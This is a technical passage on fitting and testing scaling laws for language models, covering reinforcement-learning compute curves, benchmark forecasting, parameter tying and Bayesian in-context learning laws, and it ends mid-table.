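A researcher who chooses the test after seeing the fit can usually find one that the fit passes. To avoid this, Feng and Frank (2026), in *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models*, wrote down before looking at the results what would count as an adequate fit. They trained small models, with 13.9 million and 91.6 million weights, on transcripts of speech recorded in children's homes (the BabyView data) and on machine-written dialogue for a two-year-old. The training sets came in eight sizes, doubling from 25,000 to 3.2 million words. They fitted the losses with a power law with a floor, L = L∞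 + A·N^(−β), where N is the number of words.

| Criterion | Main thresholds |
|---|---|
| The exponent is plausible and precise | β between 0.05 and 1.5, with an interval extending at most half of β either way; same answer from different starting values |
| The formula beats its rivals | AICc at least 2 below a log-linear curve, and at most 2 above a log-quadratic one |
| The fit is close and the errors show no pattern | Weighted R² of at least 0.98; no standardized error above 2.5; at most four errors in a row with the same sign |
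| The formula predicts sizes left out of the fit | At least seven of eight within two standard deviations; average error at most 1.1 times that of the log-quadratic curve |
| Separate samples of text agree | Three usable fits, consistent with the pooled one |

None of the core fits passed all five, for either kind of text or either model size. For the smaller model trained on BabyView, for example, the weighted R² (the share of the variation in loss that the curve accounts for) was 0.965, which many papers would report as a success. But AICc was 71.9 for the power law and 58.5 for the log-linear curve, in which (on the usual definition) every doubling of the text lowers the loss by the same amount. When Feng and Frank left out one size at a time, representative analyses predicted between zero and two of the eight sizes to within two standard deviations.

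R² can be high despite such poor predictions because it compares the errors with the total spread of the losses, which is large when the amount of text grows 128-fold. An R² of 0.965 leaves 3.5% of the variance unexplained, so the typical error is about 19% of the losses' typical distance from their mean. If the losses vary by much less than that across repeated samples of text, the curve misses them by many standard deviations.

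The left-out sizes were also an easy test by the standards above, since six of the eight lay between fitted sizes. The threshold of seven was strict, though. The standard deviations are rough because they come from only three samples of text at each size. Even a perfectly known curve would fall within two standard deviations only about 82% to 93% of the time, depending on whether they describe the average of the samples or a single sample. That would still be six or seven of the eight sizes.

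The power law's AICc was 13.4 higher than the log-linear curve's. Its extra constant accounts for only 5.6 of that gap, or 9.3 if the noise level also counts as a fitted constant, so the power law must have fitted worse even before the penalty. This is odd, because a power law with a tiny exponent and a very low floor can match a log-linear curve almost exactly. It should never fit much worse unless limits on its constants or an incomplete search kept it from reaching its best fit.

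Loss at this scale may still follow a power law. Feng and Frank made 20 passes over every training set, so models trained on larger sets also took more optimization steps. When they tried other settings, the original recipe was never the best, and the best was usually heavier regularization (measures against overfitting) with twice as many passes. A better-tuned recipe might give a different curve. Feng and Frank limit their conclusion to these models and this fitting procedure.

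### Extrapolating reinforcement learning

Some extrapolations do succeed. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem several times, a checker marks each attempt, and the algorithm makes the successful ones more likely. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe the resulting improvement with an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

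R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the share of correct answers after C GPU-hours of training (hours on one graphics processor), and R₀ is the share at the start. A is now the ceiling, B is the steepness, and C_mid is the compute needed for half of the total gain.

In the largest test, researchers trained a model with eight billion weights on mathematics problems for 100,000 GPU-hours. They scored it at regular intervals on 1,000 problems kept out of training. They fitted the sigmoid to the scores between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours, then extended it to 100,000, and the later scores followed it closely. They also fitted a curve to a larger model's scores up to 16,000 GPU-hours, and the scores still followed it at 45,000.

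The fitted ceiling was 0.645 whether the fit started at zero or at 5,000 GPU-hours, and a fit to the entire run gave 0.655. In three separate, shorter runs, the ceiling varied by at most 0.015 either way. A power law with a ceiling was far less stable. Fitted to the same scores, it put the ceiling at 1.0, and without the scores before 5,000 GPU-hours it gave 0.74. The actual run leveled off near 0.65. The instability was visible before the second half of the run began. When dropping the earliest points changes a constant this much, the constant is probably compensating for a wrong formula.

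The test was easier than a doubling of compute suggests, though. With the fitted B of 1.70 and C_mid of about 10,900 GPU-hours, the sigmoid has completed 93% of its rise by 50,000 GPU-hours and 98% by 100,000. The second half of the run could therefore add at most about three percentage points, and a forecast of no further improvement would have been off by no more than that. The result is strong evidence that the ceiling is not 1.0 and that this run was near its limit, but weaker evidence for the exact shape of the sigmoid.

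The ceiling also depends on the training recipe and the set of problems as much as on the model. Letting the same model write longer answers raised it from 0.610 to 0.645. In an earlier version of the recipe, computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised it from 0.52 to 0.61.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, ran a similar test on models that were still improving. They trained one copy of a 14-billion-weight model on mathematics and another on mathematics and programming. They fitted both the sigmoid and a straight line in the logarithm of compute to the first 200 training steps, then continued training to step 350, nearly twice the compute. Within the fitted range, the two formulas were hard to tell apart, with R² values that differed by at most 0.04 across ten combinations of training run and benchmark.

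In the later steps, the copy trained only on mathematics followed the straight line more closely. The copy trained on both subjects began to level off, and the sigmoid did better for it on several benchmarks and on their average. Neither formula was therefore the better choice for both runs. Forecasts were more reliable for mathematics benchmarks than for programming and planning.

The middle of a sigmoid is almost straight on a logarithmic scale, with a slope of (A − R₀)·B/4 at the midpoint. Doubling the remaining gain, A − R₀, and halving B leaves that slope unchanged, just as doubling *a* and halving *b* leaves y = abx unchanged. Scores from the straight part therefore provide little information about the ceiling.

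A fitted ceiling can depend heavily on how compute is measured. For the copy trained on both subjects, the fitted ceiling on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, was 48.5% when Cheng and colleagues measured compute in GPU-hours and 38.0% when they measured it in training steps. The model scored 36.7% at step 200. The two measures of compute were nearly proportional on logarithmic axes. Exact proportionality would have given the same ceiling, but a slight departure from it moved the ceiling by 10.5 percentage points. Cheng and colleagues therefore warn that such fitted ceilings do not establish long-run limits on performance.

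### Forecasting test scores

Predicting a larger model's score on a particular benchmark has been less successful. Most attempts relate the score to the loss in pretraining, the main stage in which a model learns to predict text. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) collected existing data on such relationships and found a close fit to a linear scaling law (a straight line, after a suitable transformation of the scores) in only 39% of cases. They also found that apparently harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend.

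*Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) fitted accuracy against scale for small models in several families and forecast the accuracy of the largest model. The median error was 21 percentage points.

Predicting larger models' scores is difficult partly because small models often score close to zero, and such scores contain almost no information about when the rise will come. Suppose the largest fitted model has a compute of 1, and two sigmoids run from 0% to 100%, one with C_mid = 100 and B = 1, the other with C_mid = 10,000 and B = 0.5. Both predict a score of 1% at a compute of 1. At 0.1 they predict 0.1% and 0.3%, which are too close to distinguish on a benchmark with a few hundred questions. At 100, the first predicts 50% and the second 9%.

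*Hinted Scaling Laws* addressed this problem by collecting more informative data. It gave the models varying amounts of help with each question, and accuracy rose smoothly with the amount of help, even for models that scored zero without it. It then fitted accuracy as a joint function of scale and help, and used the fit to predict the largest model's accuracy without help. The median error fell to 4.3 points, which suggests that the first forecasts failed largely because near-zero scores could not determine the constants, not because accuracy is unpredictable.

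### What a success or a failure implies

A successful forecast supports every setting of the constants that would have produced the same forecast. If a floor of 1.5 and a floor of 1.9 both predict the held-out loss to within the noise, the success is not evidence for one over the other. The near-optimal sets found for the Chinchilla law show how many such settings there can be. A held-out result can narrow the range, just as any other data point can, so the researcher should add it to the fit and recompute the profile. In the three-run example, adding a fourth run narrowed the interval for E, and it would have done so whether or not anyone had predicted that run's loss beforehand.

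A model can predict accurately without meaningful constants. The small neural network that Barkeshli and colleagues fitted to the Chinchilla runs predicted randomly held-out losses better than the five-constant formula, yet nobody would interpret its weights as facts about language. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) goes further by replacing the fixed formula with a learned predictor that uses more information than loss or compute.

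*Predict before you train* (2026), a study of models trained on particle-physics data, fitted a scaling law to runs below 10^19 operations and predicted the losses of five later runs, which used up to 113 times the largest fitted compute. The average error was 0.26% and the largest was 0.66%. This extrapolation is much longer than the doublings in reinforcement learning, and it shows that a scaling law can hold over two orders of magnitude. But a small percentage error in the total loss can make the fitted constants look more accurate than they are, since much of that loss may be the floor. At Chinchilla's scale, the 2022 constants and the 2024 refit predict losses that differ by under 3%, but the part above the floor is 0.23 with the 2022 constants and 0.15 with the refit.

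A failed prediction is just as ambiguous. Sometimes the fitted values are slightly off, and the error grows as the forecast extends further beyond the runs. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) points out that uncertainty in the exponent widens a forecast in proportion to the logarithm of that distance. Suppose the floor is known, the exponent has a standard error of 0.02, and the runs determine the loss above the floor well at the center of their range. The forecast of the loss above the floor is then uncertain by about 5% at ten times the central scale and 15% at a thousand times, so a miss of that size is no reason to abandon the formula.

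In other cases, predictions are poor because the functional form is wrong. *Skaling* fits several formulas to cheaper training runs and tests them on 112 expensive ones. The paper's own formula had an average error of 0.60%, and the Chinchilla formula's average error was 3.9 times as large. The Chinchilla formula did worst, at 3.47%, on runs with a near-optimal ratio of text to weights, which laboratories care about most. All the formulas were fitted to the same data with the same procedure, so the difference must come from the shape of the curve. A better estimate of α would not have fixed the Chinchilla forecasts, because α has a definite value only within that formula.

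Conditions can also change partway through training. One widely used reinforcement-learning recipe that Khatri and colleagues tested became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, as the model wrote longer answers and more of them hit the length limit. A curve could have fitted the stable period perfectly and still failed to predict what came after. Changing the training text can also make benchmark forecasts fail. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites work by Mayilvahanan and colleagues in which the link between pretraining loss and capability held across changes in scale, architecture and tokenizer, as long as the pretraining data stayed fixed.

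### Deriving the data exponent from text

Testing a prediction of the parameter itself avoids much of this ambiguity. Cagnetta and colleagues propose a theory that predicts the data exponent, which measures how fast loss falls as the amount of training text grows. They write this exponent as γ/(2β), where β is a property of the text and is unrelated to the β in the Chinchilla formula.

The argument has three steps. First, the farther apart two tokens are in a text, the less one helps predict the other. This is measured by counting how often each pair of tokens occurs *n* places apart, subtracting the frequency expected by chance, and taking the largest singular value of the resulting table, which measures the table's strongest pattern. That value falls roughly as n^(−β).

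Second, estimates of these correlations from a training text of D tokens have errors proportional to 1/√D. A correlation is detectable only if it is larger than the error, so the model can learn from tokens up to a distance n* at which (n*)^(−β) is about 1/√D, which gives n* ∝ D^(1/(2β)).

Third, the next token becomes more predictable as the number of preceding tokens, n, grows, and the gap between the remaining uncertainty and its floor shrinks as n^(−γ). A model that can use n* tokens of context therefore has an excess loss proportional to (n*)^(−γ), which equals D^(−γ/(2β)). For the children's stories in TinyStories, doubling the usable context takes about 3.4 times as much text and lowers the excess loss by about 20%.

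The last step assumes that the model quickly learns to use the context within its reach well, so that its limited reach is what limits its predictions. The researchers checked this by measuring how fast predictions from short contexts improve once the relevant correlations are detectable. For contexts of up to 12 tokens, predictions improved faster than the rate given by the overall law, as the theory requires.

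| Quantity | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| γ, from the gain in predictability with context | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| β, from the decay of correlations | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Predicted data exponent, γ/(2β) | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Fitted exponent, first 5 points of the loss curve | 0.177 to 0.195 | 0.132 to 0.155 |
| Fitted exponent, first 8 points | 0.173 to 0.185 | 0.147 to 0.161 |
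| Fitted exponent, first 12 points | 0.149 to 0.175 | – |

Converted from standard errors to 95% intervals, to match those given for the fitted exponents, the predictions span about 0.16 to 0.21 for TinyStories and 0.09 to 0.19 for WikiText. Most of that uncertainty comes from β. All the fitted intervals overlap these ranges, and the fitted exponents differ between the two texts in the predicted direction. This agreement is better evidence than a close fit, because no constant in the theory could be adjusted to match the loss curve. But the WikiText prediction is too imprecise to be a severe test, since its range also includes the value predicted for TinyStories.

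The TinyStories exponent drifts downward as the fit includes larger training sets. This is consistent with the theory, because the usable context eventually approaches the longest context the model can accept. But the researcher then has some freedom in deciding where the power law ends.

Cagnetta and colleagues fitted both the learning curves and the decay behind γ as plain power laws, without subtracting a floor. This probably has little effect on the comparison, because a neglected floor flattens both curves in much the same way when they cover similar losses. But if the floor is well above zero, 0.185 is the slope of the total loss over the observed range, and the exponent of the excess loss would be larger. That may partly explain why these values are about half the 0.37 fitted to the Chinchilla runs, though the texts and models also differ.

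If the theory is right, the loss curves for different context lengths should coincide after rescaling by γ and β. They did for most models, but for LLaMA-style models trained on TinyStories, the curves matched best with β between 0.6 and 0.7, below the measured 0.88. With β = 0.65, the formula would give a data exponent of 0.25, but the loss curve for these models was compatible with 0.185. The paper does not explain the discrepancy.

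The models in these experiments had around 100 million weights, and their usable context reached only a few tens of tokens, whereas commercial models accept 100,000 tokens or more. WikiText allows a further test of the theory without going to that scale, because its correlations decay at one rate up to about 32 tokens and at another rate beyond that. With enough training text, the usable context should pass 32 tokens, and the data exponent should then change to a value that can be calculated in advance.

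## When does tying parameters together help?

Cagnetta and colleagues calculate the data exponent from theory in advance, which leaves one fewer constant to fit in the loss curve. Most behavioral models have no such theory, but researchers can still reduce the number of constants by tying parameters, which means forcing several to share one value. For example, two families of language models might share an exponent, or all the questions in a test might share a slope, as in the Rasch model.

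Tying parameters together makes their estimates less variable because more data inform each one. It also makes the formula less flexible, and if the parameters' true values differ, the shared value is wrong for most of them. Suppose a researcher measures the scaling exponents of many model families, each with a standard error of 0.04. Whether a shared exponent or separate estimates work better depends on how much the true exponents vary relative to that error.

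| Standard deviation of the true exponents | Typical error, separate estimates | Typical error, one shared value | Typical error, partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.040 | 0.020 | 0.018 |
| 0.04 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.028 |
| 0.08 | 0.040 | 0.080 | 0.036 |

Partial pooling, in the last column, is a compromise between analyzing each group separately and merging all the data, as *A Deep Learning Method for Comparing Bayesian Hierarchical Models* (2023) describes it. It pulls each group's own estimate part of the way toward the shared mean:

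estimate = w · (own estimate) + (1 − w) · (shared mean), with w = σ₀² / (σ₀² + σₙ²)

Here σ₀ is the standard deviation of the true values across groups and σₙ is the standard error of one group's estimate. If the groups are similar or the measurements are noisy, w is small and the estimates move close together. *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (2016) proves that the average squared error of these estimates is w times that of separate estimates, so it is always smaller. The proof assumes that the shared mean, σ₀ and σₙ are known. In practice the researcher has to estimate them, which is hard with only a few groups.

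The guarantee also holds only for the average over groups. With w at 0.2, as in the first row of the table, a family whose true exponent is 0.06 above the mean would get an estimate that is 0.048 too low on average. Its typical error would be 0.049, which is larger than without pooling. Pooling biases the estimates for unusual models the most, and those are often the models a researcher wants to find.

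Pooling also cannot supply information that the data lack. If a group's own data don't constrain a parameter, its pooled estimate is the shared mean, and any precision comes from the assumption that the groups are alike. *Identifiability of Neologism Dynamics from Aggregate Corpus Counts* (2026), a study of how new words spread, tests the common claim that pooling solves the identifiability problem for single words. It simulated 40 sets of eight words, then fitted the same model with the same priors to each whole set and to one word alone. Pooling narrowed the intervals, but the experiment was too small to show that they still contained the true values as often as they should.

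### A law with more constants than its curves reveal

The Bayesian law for in-context learning shows how much tying parameters together can matter. Arora and colleagues derived it by working out how an ideal Bayesian learner would respond as it sees more examples. This learner starts with a probability for each task the prompt might contain and updates those probabilities after every example.

Let there be M possible tasks. The prior ρ_m is the probability of task m before any examples, and P_m is the probability that task m gives to the example in the prompt. To keep the algebra simple, the derivation assumes that all the examples are identical. By Bayes' rule, the weight on task m after n examples is proportional to ρ_m · P_m^n. Dividing each weight by the sum of all of them gives the updated probabilities. The probability of the next example is the average of the P_m under those updated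 probabilities:

p(n) = Σ ρ_m · P_m^(n+1) / Σ ρ_m · P_m^n

Suppose there are two tasks. The right one has a prior of 0.2 and gives each example a probability of 0.9, while the wrong one has a prior of 0.8 and gives each example a probability of 0.3. With no examples, p is 0.42. It rises to 0.56 after one example, 0.72 after two and 0.82 after three, then approaches 0.9.

Real examples contain several tokens, and some are more informative than others, so the final law replaces n with K·n, where K is a fitted efficiency coefficient. If K is 2, each example counts as two.

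To describe all M tasks together, the law needs an M × M table of probabilities. Row k contains the probabilities that each task gives to examples from task k. With enough examples, the curve for task k levels off at the diagonal entry, P_kk, so a researcher can read that value from the data. The other M² − M entries are the probabilities under the wrong tasks. No curve levels off at these values, and they affect only how the curves approach their ceilings.

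We can learn little about the individual wrong tasks from the curve's path between its start and end. In the example, we can replace the wrong task with two, each with a prior of 0.4. These give the examples probabilities of 0.2 and 0.4 instead of 0.3. The new curve still starts at 0.42 and ends at 0.9, and in between it never differs from the old one by more than 0.02.

Arora and colleagues therefore tied the off-diagonal entries in two ways. Tying by row makes examples from a given task equally probable under every wrong task. Tying by column makes each task assign the same probability to all examples from other tasks. They call their preferred scheme "scoring-wise" and the alternative "sampling-wise". Their main text and appendix describe the scoring-wise scheme differently, but the final formula has one wrong-task probability per curve, which requires tying by row.

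For five tasks, the untied law has 25 probabilities, five priors and K, or 31 constants. Either tie reduces the 20 off-diagonal entries to five, which leaves 16. (Only the ratios of the priors affect the curve, so one constant in each count is redundant.)

### The test on networks with a known prior

To test the law, Arora and colleagues trained small networks with the same design as GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on text from five hidden Markov models. Each Markov model supplied an equal share of the documents, so the true prior was 0.2 for each. The networks had between one and 16 layers and were trained with about the same amount of compute. The researchers then prompted each network with short sequences from a single Markov model, each three to ten tokens long, and recorded the probability it gave to the correct last token of each sequence. The networks with one or two layers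 did not learn from the examples, so the averages cover only the other five networks.

The earlier comparison of four laws, on whole curves and on forecasts from the first 5% of the points, used these networks. The table adds the untied Bayesian law and the sampling-wise tie. Errors in the table are root-mean-square errors divided by the mean probability.

| Law | Constants for five tasks | Error when fitted to all points | Error on the rest when fitted to the first 5% |
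|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 15 | 0.0274 | 0.0621 |
| Bounded power law | 20 | 0.0272 | 0.1138 |
| Logistic | 20 | 0.0268 | 0.0814 |
| Bayesian, untied | 31 | 0.0269 | 0.1820 |
| Bayesian, scoring-wise tie | 16 | 0.0279 | 0.0493 |
| Bayesian, sampling-wise tie | 16 | 0.0279 | 0.0603 |

Untying the parameters improved the fit to the full curves by 0.001. In extrapolation, it made the error almost four times as large and turned the best law in the table into the worst, because there was too little data to fit the untied law. The networks could accept at most 1,024 tokens, so a curve for ten-token examples has about 93 points, and the 5% used for fitting is four or five. Five such curves supply about two dozen points, fewer than the untied law's 31 constants.

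The tied versions also constrained the wrong-task probability to stay below the right-task probability, and the paper describes no such constraint for the untied law. This constraint could explain part of the improvement, although Arora and colleagues say it slightly harmed performance.

The result is better evidence for tying parameters than for the Bayesian idea. With the sampling-wise tie, the Bayesian law barely beat the power law, which isn't based on Bayes' rule. Switching between two ties changed the error by 0.011, nearly as much as the 0.013 gap between the best Bayesian version and the power law.

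The advantage also faded as the researchers fitted more of each curve. When they fitted the first 10%, the scoring-wise law was best for the two shallowest of the five networks and the power law was best for the other three. At 50%, all four laws they compared were within 0.002 of one another for every network. This is expected, since tying parameters stabilizes a fit most when there is little data. On seven publicly released language models, with up to 405 billion weights, the researchers compared only fits to the full curves, and most of the differences between laws were not statistically significant. The evidence that tying improves extrapolation therefore comes from the small networks.

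Arora and colleagues describe the fitted priors as somewhat noisy but roughly uniform, like the known prior, and closer to uniform when the examples were longer. They don't give a figure for the error. A uniform prior is also easy to recover, because a fit that treats all five processes alike will return one whether or not the curves contain any information about the mixture. Training on unequal shares, such as half the documents from one process, would have been a harder test. It would be worth running because the researchers go on to use fitted priors to interpret post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

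### Sharing exponents between training algorithms

Tying parameters can also help with scaling laws. In *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers*, Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues (2026) compared five training algorithms on models with 50 million to 1.5 billion weights. They first fitted the Chinchilla formula separately for each algorithm. When they left out one run at a time and refitted, A for the widely used AdamW algorithm was 4,966 with a standard deviation of 4,612. A and α shifted together, keeping A/N^α almost constant, and B and β shifted together similarly, as in the refits of the Chinchilla runs.

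They then replaced the separate fits with one formula:

L = E + A/(ρ_N · N)^α + B/(ρ_D · D)^β

All the algorithms share E, A, α, B and β. Each has its own multipliers on model size and data, ρ_N and ρ_D, which are unrelated to the priors above. An algorithm with ρ_D = 2 gets as much from its training text as AdamW would from twice as much text. The runs determine only the combination A/ρ_N^α, not A and ρ_N separately, so the researchers set AdamW's multipliers to 1 and estimated the shared constants from the AdamW runs. For five algorithms, this reduces 25 constants to 13.

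When fitted to models with under a billion weights, the tied law predicted the losses of the 1.5-billion-weight models with less than half the squared error of the separate fits. But it was less accurate within the fitted range, where the separate fits had errors of 1.1 to 1.4 × 10⁻⁵. Under the tied law, the four algorithms other than AdamW had errors of about 3 × 10⁻⁴ for one family of models and 4 to 7 × 10⁻⁵ for the other. So the tied law can predict the losses of larger models better even though its central assumption may be false.

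There are some signs that the data exponent β differs between training algorithms. In the separate fits, β was 0.38 for AdamW and between 0.24 and 0.27 for the other four algorithms. This gap could be noise, because the spread from leaving out single runs understates the standard error by a factor of about √(n − 1) for n runs. But the paper's theory also implies that, for a simplified problem, an accelerated version of gradient descent has a larger exponent than the plain version. Reconciling this with a shared β requires an extra transformation of the loss. Ramani and Jain also found different exponents for different algorithms, with consistently steeper ones for those that rescale their updates according to the shape of the loss surface.

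Muon, a newer algorithm, had a multiplier ρ_D of 2.08 in one family of models and 1.41 in the other. If the exponents really differ, Muon's advantage grows or shrinks with scale, and each multiplier is an average over the model sizes the researchers trained. Volkova and colleagues therefore say that the multipliers hold only within the fitted range.

### Sharing slopes between model families

Benchmark scores present a harder version of the same problem, because a developer may release only two or three models in a family. Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, dealt with this by tying parameters in two directions at once. Their law assumes that a few underlying skills determine a model's scores on all twelve benchmarks. For a model with s weights and t training tokens, each skill is

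skill = (family's starting level) + b₁ log s + b₂ log t + b₃ log s · log t

Every family has its own starting level, but all families share the slopes b₁, b₂ and b₃. The predicted score is an S-shaped function of a weighted sum of the skills plus a constant for the benchmark. With three skills and f families, the law has 69 + 3f constants. A standard alternative that gives every family its own starting level on every benchmark has 36 + 12f. For 30 families, the law has 159 constants and the alternative has 396.

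The main test held out all but the smallest model of one family at a time and predicted the larger models' scores. Sloth's errors were similar to or lower than those of a version that treated every benchmark separately, so sharing skills across benchmarks did little to reduce accuracy. Also letting each family have its own slope required at least two models from the held-out family, and a test with the two smallest gave similar results. But a slope fitted to two models is very noisy and could easily predict worse than a shared slope even if the families really differed. This test therefore supports using a shared slope for forecasting, but it doesn't show that the families have the same slope.

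Sloth also includes a theorem about which of its parameters the data can determine in a simpler version of the law, where the researcher fixes the S-shaped curve and each benchmark's chance-level score in advance. Once the skills have an average of zero, the data determine the benchmark constants, but not the benchmark weights, Λ, or the coefficients that produce the skills, B. For a suitable invertible matrix M, replacing Λ with ΛM and B with B(Mᵀ)⁻¹ leaves every predicted score unchanged. If the researcher requires the skills to be uncorrelated and to have equal variance, M can only rotate or reflect them, which still leaves infinitely many possible values for Λ and B.

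Suppose a benchmark depends on two skills as 0.8 × reasoning + 0.6 × knowledge. Define two new skills, u = (reasoning + knowledge)/√2 and v = (reasoning − knowledge)/√2. The same benchmark is then 0.99u + 0.14v, so it looks like an almost pure test of u. Both descriptions fit any set of scores equally well, so collecting more scores can't determine which is right.

Maia Polo and colleagues chose a rotation that gives most benchmarks a large weight on few skills, then named the skills by their own judgment. They found that "reasoning" depends mainly on model size and only slightly on the amount of training text. A different rotation would mix the skills differently and change the slopes behind this finding, but it would leave the predicted scores the same. When the researchers repeated the analysis with two and four skills, the findings about reasoning held up, but "instruction following"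 merged with other skills when there were two, and its interpretation no longer held when there were four.

### When the tie creates the finding

If a researcher imposes one slope on all models, the fit cannot show that the slopes differ. This limitation can be easy to miss when the assumption is several steps away from the conclusion.

Tying exponents helps, for example, when estimating algorithmic progress, meaning how much less compute a newer method needs to reach the same loss. Suppose the loss above the floor is A₁·C^(−α) for the old method and A₂·C^(−α) for the new one, where C is compute. The old method then needs (A₁/A₂)^(1/α) times as much compute to match the new one. This ratio doesn't depend on the loss, so a single number describes the improvement at every scale, which wouldn't be true if the exponents differed.

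*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) fitted a scaling law to published results from many language models, keeping the exponents constant over time in its main analysis. As a check, the study also let the exponents vary over time, but the estimated rates of change were only about 0.001 to 0.01, and allowing this did not improve cross-validation results. It concluded that the effect was negligible. It estimated that the total improvement between 2012 and 2023 was a factor of about 22,000.

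Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) got a different answer in a controlled experiment. For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, they trained small models of three kinds on the same text and fitted a separate compute exponent to each. The exponent was 0.067 for the LSTM, the leading design before the transformer, and 0.093 for a modern transformer. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to bring the loss to 3.4 above the floor, and 29 times as much to bring it to 2.5 above the floor. A shared exponent would have hidden this widening gap and suggested that a laboratory with a small budget gained as much from the new design as one with a large budget.

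Letting tied parameters vary separately can reveal a difference between them only if the data are good enough to show it. The earlier check probably missed the difference between exponents because it used published models, which differ in size, training text, tokenizer and tuning all at once. Those differences can easily hide a gap of 0.026.

Gundlach and colleagues also found support for some ties. A transformer without several post-2017 improvements had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern transformer's, and changing the training algorithm made little difference. A constant multiplier is therefore a reasonable approximation for those improvements at the scales they tested. Their analysis also ties the floor, using 1.9 for all three designs. They checked this by fitting the floor separately for each design, which gave values close to 1.9, and by trying shared floors from 1.6 to 2.2,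 which changed the exponents relatively little. However, the separate fits are weak evidence for a common floor, because the fitted curve puts even the largest transformer about 2 above it.

Freeing the exponents makes the estimated gain less precise. Extrapolated to 2023 compute budgets, the experiments imply a total gain of 3,360 times over the LSTM. When the researchers varied the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25% either way, holding the loss at 10^16 operations fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The largest models tested had under 30 million weights, and better tuning might improve the LSTM's exponent. The experiments are good evidence that one multiplier doesn't fit all scales, but they don't reliably show what the multiplier is at the scale of a commercial model.

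### How to test a tie

Before tying parameters together, a researcher should state in words what the tie implies. Arora and colleagues' row-wise tie implies that text from one process is equally improbable under each of the other four. The shared slopes in Sloth imply that two families with the same size and amount of text gain equally in skill from the same increase in either. Stating the implication can show that a tie is plausible, that it is a harmless approximation, or that it assumes the hypothesis the study was meant to test.

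The next step is to refit the model without the tie and compare the two fits' errors on held-out data. It is often better to compare the tied fit with a partially pooled one, because completely separate estimates may be too noisy for a fair comparison. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a trial of whether language models help novices with laboratory tasks, fitted some models with an independent effect for each of five tasks and others with partially pooled effects, then used leave-one-out cross-validation to choose a pooled model.

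For forecasting, the fit with the lower error beyond the fitted range is the sensible choice, even if the constraint that ties its parameters together is only approximately true.

Lower error from a tied fit does not show that the parameters are equal, because a tied fit can also have lower error when they differ by less than the noise in separate estimates. Simulation can show which differences would have been detectable in the data. Suppose two families each have three models, with relative sizes of 1, 3.16 and 10, and benchmark scores vary with a standard deviation of two percentage points for reasons unrelated to size. The standard error of the difference between the families' slopes is then 4 points per tenfold increase in size. Even if one family gained 5 points more than the other from every tenfold increase, the comparison would usually find no significant difference.

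Finally, the researcher should check whether the conclusion holds without the tie. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026) uses several data sets on children's vocabularies to estimate how quickly word learning speeds up. Its main analysis fits each data set separately. A second analysis fits them all together and pulls the estimated variation among children in small data sets toward the typical value. The two analyses gave very similar parameters, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the pooling.

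If the tied and untied fits lead to different conclusions and held-out error doesn't show which fit is better, the researcher should report both. If a conclusion only restates the assumption behind the tie, such as that one model's advantage over another is the same at every scale, no result could have contradicted it. The same problem arises for time horizons, which describe how long a task a model can complete, when the fit forces every model to share one slope.

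## Does a fitted prior measure what a model believes?

Arora and colleagues use the priors fitted with their Bayesian law to interpret post-training. They conclude that post-training makes unwanted behavior less likely initially but leaves intact the model's ability to learn it from examples. This conclusion holds only if the learning curve determines the prior and the prior behaves like a belief held before seeing the evidence.

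### A logistic curve with Bayesian names

For a single task, the law compares two hypotheses. Either the examples come from that task, with prior ρ⁺, or they come from something else, with prior ρ⁻ = 1 − ρ⁺. The next example has probability P⁺ under the first hypothesis and P⁻ under the second, and K is again the efficiency coefficient. After n examples, the odds in favor of the right task are

(ρ⁺/ρ⁻) · (P⁺/P⁻)^(Kn)

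The logarithm of these odds is a straight line, a + bn, with a = log(ρ⁺/ρ⁻) and b = K·log(P⁺/P⁻). The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts log-odds back into a probability. As before, the prediction averages P⁺ and P⁻ over the two hypotheses, so

p(n) = P⁻ + (P⁺ − P⁻)·σ(a + bn)

This is an ordinary logistic curve with four constants: a lower level, an upper level, an offset and a slope. A researcher who had never heard of Bayes' rule could fit it and get the same predictions. Conversely, anyone can translate a rising logistic curve with levels between 0 and 1 into Bayesian terms by setting ρ⁺ = σ(a) and K = b/log(P⁺/P⁻). A close fit to one curve therefore can't show that the Bayesian names are right. (Fitting several tasks together is slightly more restrictive, because they share K and a single set of priors.)

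Different parts of the curve determine different constants. The upper level is P⁺. Near that level, each example multiplies the remaining gap by e^(−b), which determines b. The midpoint of the rise is at n = −a/b. The lower level, P⁻, is visible only if the curve starts with a flat stretch, which requires a small prior. With a larger prior, the curve is already rising at n = 0, and its value there, P⁻ + (P⁺ − P⁻)ρ⁺, depends on both the prior ρ⁺ and the lower level.

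If the data cover only the upper tail, where a + bn is large, the curve is approximately

p(n) ≈ P⁺ − (P⁺ − P⁻)·e^(−a)·e^(−bn)

The data then determine P⁺, b and the product (P⁺ − P⁻)·e^(−a), but not P⁻ and a separately. They don't determine K either, because converting b to K requires P⁻. The table shows four settings with the same upper tail, all with P⁺ = 0.9 and b = 1.10. The second is the two-task example from the previous section.

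| P⁻ | Prior ρ⁺ | K | p at n = 0 | n = 2 | n = 4 | n = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.300 | 0.700 | 0.871 | 0.897 |
| 0.3 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.420 | 0.715 | 0.872 | 0.897 |
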